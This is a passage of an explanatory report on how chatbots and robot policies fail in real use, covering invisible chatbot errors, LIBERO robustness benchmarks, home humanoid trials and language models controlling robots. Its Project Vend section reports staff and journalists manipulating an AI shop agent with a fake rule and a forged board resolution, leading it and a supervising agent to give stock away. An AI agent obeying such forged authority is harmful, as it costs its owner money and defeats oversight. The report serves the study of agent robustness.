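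In 79 percent of the failures (78 percent in the first version), the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, so a company that relied on complaints would have missed them. Many of these failures were confident wrong answers that the user did not challenge, or answers to a slightly different question from the one asked.

Users who don't react to a failure may still have noticed it. In the first version, 63.5 percent of the transcripts contained only one message from the user, so there was no later message in which the user could object. Among longer conversations, 54.7 percent of failures drew no visible reaction, which is a better estimate of how often people don't object to a mistake when they have the chance.

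The overall failure rate is much less certain. It was 18 percent of conversations in the first version and 41.7 percent of a sample of 2,000 single-message exchanges under the revised method. The samples differ, but a gap that wide suggests the rate depends heavily on how strict the automatic reader is.

Potts and Sudhof then gave the same 2,000 prompts to recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the failure rate fell below 10 percent for the newer ones. This is real progress, but perhaps less than it seems, because the models grading the answers were now no more capable than the models writing them and may have missed the same mistakes. Most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user was there to react. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still went ahead without asking for a needed clarification in 21.7 percent of cases, compared with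 39.5 percent in the original conversations.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof point out that experts dominate this field and can check the results, and a programmer finds out quickly when code doesn't run. Likewise, people who probe a chatbot freely should be able to catch wrong answers about subjects they know well, as the rock climbers did, but may be impressed by wrong answers about an illness they have never heard of.

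### A shopkeeper that customers could talk round

Some chatbots now act as agents that can place orders or change prices as well as reply. The people they deal with may want something that the agent's owner doesn't. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the safety firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a little refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked and avoid going bankrupt.

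According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Claudius lost money in the first phase of this trial, Project Vend, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the business became profitable and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic still thought the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was wide.

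In November 2025, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* became customers of a newer version of Claudius. Joanna Stern, who had tried out the Neo humanoid the month before, described the result in an article that To Vima republished. Within days, the agent had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes". It also ordered a live fish. In an account quoted by FlowingData, Stern says that Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told Claudius it was breaking a company rule and must stop charging. The rule was plainly fake, but Claudius set every price to zero.

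The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that the losses passed $1,000 within three weeks. Adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise the first didn't help, because staff forged a board resolution and both agents accepted it.

These customers fall between ordinary users and a red team. Wanting free snacks is normal, but forging a board resolution is an attack. They also had weeks to experiment and learn from each other's successes, which few laboratory tests allow. An agent that runs a shop is also more exposed than one that gives advice, because one persuasive customer can change the price for everyone. The newsroom trial showed that determined people could manipulate this agent, but it didn't measure how often an average customer would. Anthropic's models have also changed several times since.

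### Whether to blame the user

Defenders of chatbots can argue that people caused many of these failures. The Oxford participants left out symptoms, the ChatBench participants asked vague questions and the journalists lied. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) similarly argues that when instructions are split across turns, performance drops because models misinterpret what users mean, rather than because they lack ability.

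This is right about competence, since a model that names a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time does not lack the medical knowledge. But the Oxford control group, who were similar people with the same scenarios and no more medical training, did better without a chatbot. The user also can't be to blame when two nearly identical descriptions of a bleed around the brain lead to opposite advice. The training results also suggest that the fault is not only the user's, since Llama-3.1-8B gained 27 points on split instructions while the method of revealing them stayed the same. An adviser to the public has to cope with people who don't know what to mention, and a model can evidently learn part of that skill.

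The objection about the interface is stronger, because people in both the Oxford study and ChatBench used a chat window that the researchers had built, not the companies' own apps. Oxford's window reached the models through an API, the connection that programmers use. An app may add its own instructions, memory and search. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that scores can differ between the two, so people using the actual products might have done better or worse.

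Varying the chatbot and the user separately would help show how much each contributes to the failures. A researcher could send the incomplete opening messages from Oxford to a current model and count how often it asks for the missing symptoms. They could also give the same chatbot to nurses and to people without medical training, to find out how much depends on knowing what to mention. Old transcripts are of limited use beyond the first message, because the user's later messages stay the same even when the model's replies change. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own experiment. A patient whom the chatbot had asked about a stiff neck would have typed something else, and finding out what requires another trial with people.

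## Robots in unfamiliar rooms and changed scenes

A robot's movements change what its cameras see next, so testers can't judge a new policy from recordings of an old one. Similarly, they can't properly test a new chatbot on messages a patient sent to an earlier one. Testers have to let the new policy act, either in a simulator or in a real room. Most of the detailed evidence comes from simulators, where a program can move one object and leave everything else unchanged.

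### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model runs in a loop:

1. The robot's cameras take pictures, and the policy receives them along with the written instruction.
2. The policy outputs a short queue of movements, which roboticists call an action chunk.
3. The robot carries out some or all of the queue without consulting the policy again.
4. The cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts over.

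CogACT2 queues 30 movements, while π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, queues ten in the LIBERO tests. Queues save computing time, but until the next pictures arrive, the robot acts on a view that may be out of date.

Developers train most of these policies by imitation, adjusting the network until its movements match those of human operators in the same situation. Suppose that in all 50 demonstrations of the soup task, the can stands within a centimetre of one spot. The network could learn to find the can in the picture and reach for it, or to reach for that spot. Both habits match the demonstrations equally well and pass a test with the can in its usual place, but only the first works if someone moves the can 20 centimetres.

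The standard LIBERO test can't distinguish between these habits. Its starting positions vary, but *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the variations are too small to see.

### Moving the target

LIBERO-Pro changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the background. Zhou and colleagues ran three policies on it and reported that scores fell from above 90 percent to 0.0, which describes the worst cases. On one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the objects had moved, but π0.5 still succeeded 38 percent of the time. It also tolerated shifts about twice as large as the other two did before its success rate fell to zero.

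The researchers also tried changes that a curious visitor might try. The instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and put it in the basket. When they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still went for the dressing. The policy outputs only movements, so it couldn't report that the bottle was missing, and nobody had trained it on gibberish, but it could have stayed still. The policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when given both tasks in one instruction.

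In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) averaged π0.5's LIBERO-Pro results over all four groups of tasks. The policy scored 96.9 percent on standard LIBERO, 20.8 percent when objects swapped places and 0.75 percent when it got a different task in a familiar scene. Its average over four kinds of change was 53.3 percent, so it must have averaged about 96 percent on the other two, reworded instructions and restyled objects. The policy was therefore robust as long as the movement it had learned was still the right one. In 2026, CogACT2 also coped far better with reworded instructions than with moved objects.

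### Seven kinds of change

At about the same time, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies while varying seven features of the scene one by one. These are the success rates of three of them:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
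| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Position of the main camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |

A person can easily pick up a can with their head tilted. But a robot policy that has learned which movement goes with which picture gets a different picture whenever the camera moves, even though the can is in the same place.

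A second camera on the robot's wrist helps, because it moves with the gripper. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera scored only 16.8 percent when the main camera was shifted. With the main camera blacked out, three models still succeeded 43 to 67 percent of the time using the wrist view alone.

"Object layout" covers both adding distracting objects and moving the target. When the researchers separated the two, adding objects made little difference to five of the policies, while moving the target caused a large drop in performance.

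To test whether the scores for reworded instructions reflect an understanding of language, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. Its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks but fell significantly on the longest tasks, so the policy did use the words there. They then changed the target in some instructions, for example asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the policy had learned to pick up the soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually still carried out the original task.

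If every demonstration in a scene goes with the same instruction, the network can predict the movement from the picture alone, without learning what the words mean. On a benchmark that only reworded instructions, ignoring the words would have looked like a strength. Changing the target makes the habitual response wrong, as the twin questions in CORE-100 do.

### When the scene changes mid-task

People who share a room with a robot will also move things while it is working. This is hard to test by hand because no two runs are quite alike, and a robot that fails after someone slides a can away might have failed anyway. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem by running every task in pairs.

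The simulator first runs the task undisturbed and records the robot's actions. It then restores the starting state and replays those actions until the gripper is close to the object. There it makes one change, such as moving the target, shifting the camera or inserting an obstacle, and the policy continues from that point. Because the two runs are identical until then, the researchers can attribute any difference in outcome to the change.

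They ran fourteen policies on 8,000 pairs each. The results for MolmoAct2, which had the highest success rate after a change, were as follows:

| | Succeeded with the change | Failed with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded undisturbed | 5,091 | 1,336 |
| Failed undisturbed | 264 | 1,309 |

MolmoAct2 succeeded in 6,427 undisturbed runs (80.3 percent) and 5,355 disturbed ones (66.9 percent), a net loss of 13.4 percentage points. The undisturbed score is well below the usual LIBERO scores because the scenes come from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Pro and are already altered. The disturbance caused 1,336 of the 6,427 successful runs (20.8 percent) to fail, but this was partly offset by 264 runs that succeeded only when disturbed.

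All fourteen policies lost between 11.0 and 25.7 points. SmolVLA lost the least, but that isn't good evidence of robustness because it had few points to lose. It succeeded in only 26.1 percent of undisturbed runs, and the changes turned 56.1 percent of those successes into failures. Moving the target did the most damage to eleven of the fourteen policies, while lighting changes generally had mild effects.

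A robot with movements still in its queue may go on reaching for a place the can has just left. After a change, π0.5 typically carried out two leftover movements before it received a new picture, and two other policies carried out seven. To test whether this caused the failures, the researchers varied how often four of the policies received new pictures. At every setting they tried, success was still 11 to 23 points lower with a change than without one. X-VLA did worse with more frequent pictures, succeeding in 10.8 percent of disturbed runs when it received them after every two movements and 39.2 percent when it received them after every sixteen.

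A further experiment separated the effect of a new camera position from the effect of being interrupted. Zhang and colleagues applied the same camera shift either midway or before the robot started:

| Policy | No shift | Shift at the start | Shift midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three policies did better when the camera moved midway than when the view was new from the start, probably because they had already made some progress with the familiar view. When X-VLA failed after a midway move, the main cause was the new view, though a visitor who had bumped the camera would naturally have blamed the interruption.

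### Recovery in 2026

Newer policies do better in changed scenes. The 2025 policy OpenVLA-OFT scores 69.6 percent over all 10,030 altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a policy trained only on the standard tasks, where it scored 96.75 percent. It succeeded in 8,027 of the altered tasks, or 80 percent, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7 percent without training on altered scenes, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent.

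These averages can hide serious weaknesses. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scored 88.6 percent on reworded instructions but 9.8 percent when the camera moved. The policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) handled a moved camera better, scoring 77.2 percent, but scored only 53.5 percent under changed lighting. Its overall score fell from 80.4 percent on the mildest of five levels of change to 53.3 percent on the most severe.

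Training on altered scenes can remove a weakness quickly. ZimaBlue's score with a moved camera rose from 58.1 to 95.4 percent after training on examples from LIBERO-Plus. This is useful if buyers will move cameras, but such changes are then no longer new to the policy. To find out whether the policy had become more adaptable in general, testers would need to try a kind of change that was not in the new training.

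A general-purpose language model can also control the robot. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to do this by trial and error in a simulator, without demonstrations. Before each move, it looks at the scene, reasons in writing and chooses the gripper's next position. On standard LIBERO it scored 74.4 percent, far below π0.5's 96.9 percent. But it scored 57.4 percent on new tasks in familiar scenes, compared with 0.75 percent for π0.5, and 57.5 percent when objects swapped places, compared with 20.8 percent. Choosing by the standard score would therefore favor π0.5, even though it is much worse at following new instructions.

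The strongest general models have nearly solved some of these tests. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on several tests derived from LIBERO, including LIBERO-Pro, when it could study demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Without such help, in tests by Tang and colleagues, it scored only 80.6 percent even on standard LIBERO.

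This history supports both sides of the argument about testing. Fixed tests measured all these failures, and other teams later used them to measure the recovery. But each new version revealed only failures under conditions its designers had thought to vary. LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus do not change the scene during a run, so neither could have measured what LIBERO-MAX measured a year later.

### Home trials and remote operators

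Nobody has a list of everything that might change in a real home. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* notes that homes vary far more than highways, and that engineers therefore design many robots to do one job in a well-defined space, such as carrying totes in a warehouse. A humanoid for the home has to work without those limits on its tasks and surroundings.

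The best-known home trial is still Joanna Stern's session with 1X's Neo, which a remote operator steered throughout. According to Notebookcheck, the unit was a predecessor of the model that 1X planned to sell in 2026, and it handled the vacuum cleaner very well. Because a person was steering, that result reflects the robot's hardware and the operator's skill.

Controlling a robot from a distance in this way is called teleoperation, and 1X plans to keep using it after the sale. In the company's "expert mode", an operator takes over tasks that Neo can't yet do alone. Recordings from customers' homes go back to 1X as training data. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said Neo would do "most of the things in your home autonomously" when it shipped in 2026, though the quality would vary at first.

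Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, doubted this and wrote that he had yet to see any humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish. For laundry, he listed emptying the pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting the clothes away. This standard is demanding, since a machine that only folded would still be useful to many people. But listing every step is a good way to come up with tests, because companies tend to film the step that works, and someone who does the washing every week knows what comes before and after it.

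In the middle of 2026, humanoid robots could still do much less than their marketing claimed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons* (2026), people who build humanoids made much more modest claims at the Robotics Summit in Boston in late May than those in the brochures. University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* quotes Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, as saying that most of the humanoids people see either have a remote operator or are limited to very specific paths and chores. It also mentions an exception, the humanoid Figure 03, which can tidy a living room by itself.

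Live demonstrations can mislead even without editing. Understanding AI describes an October 2024 event at which Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks. Elon Musk told the guests that this was "not a canned video" and that the robots would walk among them. Seeing a robot hand over a drink in person rules out video editing but not a remote operator. In February 2026, humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree performed a martial arts routine with human dancers on live television. The performance was strong evidence of balance and coordination but little evidence of how the robots would cope with an unfamiliar room, because the moves in a routine are set in advance.

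Spectators can't easily tell by watching whether a person is controlling the robot remotely. Cutting the robot's internet connection would stop a remote operator, but it would also stop any policy that runs on a distant server. The best method is usually to ask the maker, as reporters did with Neo.

### The sweet potato and the air fryer

Physical Intelligence published a more informative open-ended trial of one of its own policies in *π0.7* (2026). The company's researchers wanted to know whether the policy could use kitchen appliances for which they had collected no demonstrations. They told a robot to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". After a few false starts, it did part of the task but didn't finish.

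A fixed test that counted only complete successes would have recorded a failure and ended there. The researchers instead talked the robot through the job one step at a time, as one might with a person new to the appliance, and it did much better. This suggests that it could already make most of the movements and mainly lacked a plan for ordering them. In Firestone's terms, the first attempt had understated its competence. The researchers then used their spoken instructions to train a second program that breaks the task into steps, and with it the robot could do the job without a coach.

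It is hard to say how new the task was. Physical Intelligence searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in someone's home. It also found some relevant material in a public collection called DROID, in which, according to BusinessGhana, another robot had put a plastic bottle into an air fryer. General knowledge about air fryers probably also came from the web data used in training. The developers needed a long search to find this out, so a visiting reporter has no way to know whether a chore is new to the robot. One of the company's researchers said it was very hard to track down where the knowledge came from, "or where it will succeed or fail".

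The announcement's videos show individual attempts, so they can't establish how often the robot would succeed with a different air fryer or a larger potato. The company also chose which appliances to show, but it included the unfinished attempt, which makes the successes more credible.

### General-purpose models at the controls

Robots in late 2026 differ from those of a year earlier mainly because general-purpose language models can now control them directly. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models first planned tasks for other programs to carry out, then wrote code that computed the movements, and in 2026 began to issue low-level commands themselves.

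An informal test in September 2026 made this ability famous. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of its employees connected the model to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the fifth version of the painting astonishingly good. The experimenter worked for the company and had several tries, so the test doesn't show how reliable the model was. But open-ended probing can evidently reveal unexpected strengths as well as weaknesses.

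More systematic tests soon followed. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks for a simulated humanoid, with ten scored attempts at each. Every attempt takes place in a different room with new lighting and a new layout. The models first get five practice runs per task and may keep notes, so the tasks themselves are familiar. GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

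The total of 61 successes in 100 attempts is a poor guide to how well the robot does a particular task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. Those four tasks account for 40 of its successes. It succeeded in only 21 of its other 60 attempts, or 35 percent. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. A visitor who asked for a tune would therefore judge the robot very differently from one who asked for help with laundry.

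Results on real robots are lower but rising quickly. The robotics company XDOF's test gives a two-armed robot 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time on this test, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It could also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. The smaller model that Tang and colleagues trained in simulation succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real robot it had never controlled (exact 95 percent confidence interval, about 41 to 77 percent).

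Playground measured a similar acceleration on five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Robots can be much more reliable in a narrower job. Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. This is good evidence that robots can do factory work, but much weaker evidence that they can do housework, because a production line is a well-defined space.

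Some of the gap between simulated and real scores comes from how a robot recovers from mistakes. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, allowing ten times as many steps roughly tripled the model's success rate on one simulated benchmark, because the model detected failed movements and tried again. The researchers couldn't rely on repeated attempts with eight types of real robot, since safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time restrict retries. The model was good at picking things up from a table and repositioned a camera to get a better view, but it had difficulty with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks.

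The same researchers built a prototype of a more realistic test, in which people state tasks in everyday language and the simulated world keeps moving while the model thinks. The model's observations were sometimes out of date by the time it acted. It could also lose track of side effects, such as leaving a refrigerator open after taking something out. A person in the kitchen would notice the open door, but an automatic check on whether, say, the milk had reached the table would miss it.

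### Falls, slow arms and other mechanical faults

A robot may fail in an unfamiliar room for reasons other than novelty. A humanoid, for example, may fall because of a worn joint, a weak battery or a slippery floor. In some humanoids, a slower model interprets the instruction and selects an action, while a separate fast controller handles walking and balance. If such a robot falls on stage, the model may have selected the right action, but viewers are still likely to remember the fall and count it against the robot's intelligence.

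The simulated tests avoid much of this confusion. LIBERO's arm doesn't wear out or overheat, so mechanical trouble can't explain why π0.5's score fell from 96.9 to 20.8 percent after a program moved the can. With real robots, testers can spread the attempts over several machines. XDOF used six identical workstations, partly to keep the quirks of one machine from distorting the results.

Teleoperation makes demonstrations hard to interpret, but it helps find the cause of a failure. Neo was slow to load the dishwasher even though a person was making the decisions, so the delay came from the robot's body, the remote link or the operator's skill. A better policy might not have removed all of it.

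Physical Intelligence also compared π0.7 with human operators in another experiment. The policy folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry recordings. Skilled operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience and had folded laundry with a different robot, then tried the heavy arms for the first time. The policy succeeded about as often as they did. Without this comparison, a reader might have blamed the policy for every failure, even though the arms are hard to control and their grippers are imprecise.

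A tester could use the same method to check whether an unfamiliar kitchen is what defeats a robot. These invented results show how often an operator and a policy load a dishwasher with the same robot, out of 20 attempts each:

| | Kitchen used in training | New kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | 19 | 18 |
| Policy | 17 | 6 |

The operator's scores show that the robot's body can do the job in both kitchens, so the unfamiliar surroundings probably caused the policy's drop from 17 to 6. If the operator had also scored only 6 in the new kitchen, the first thing to check for would have been a physical obstacle, such as a rack too low for the arms to reach.
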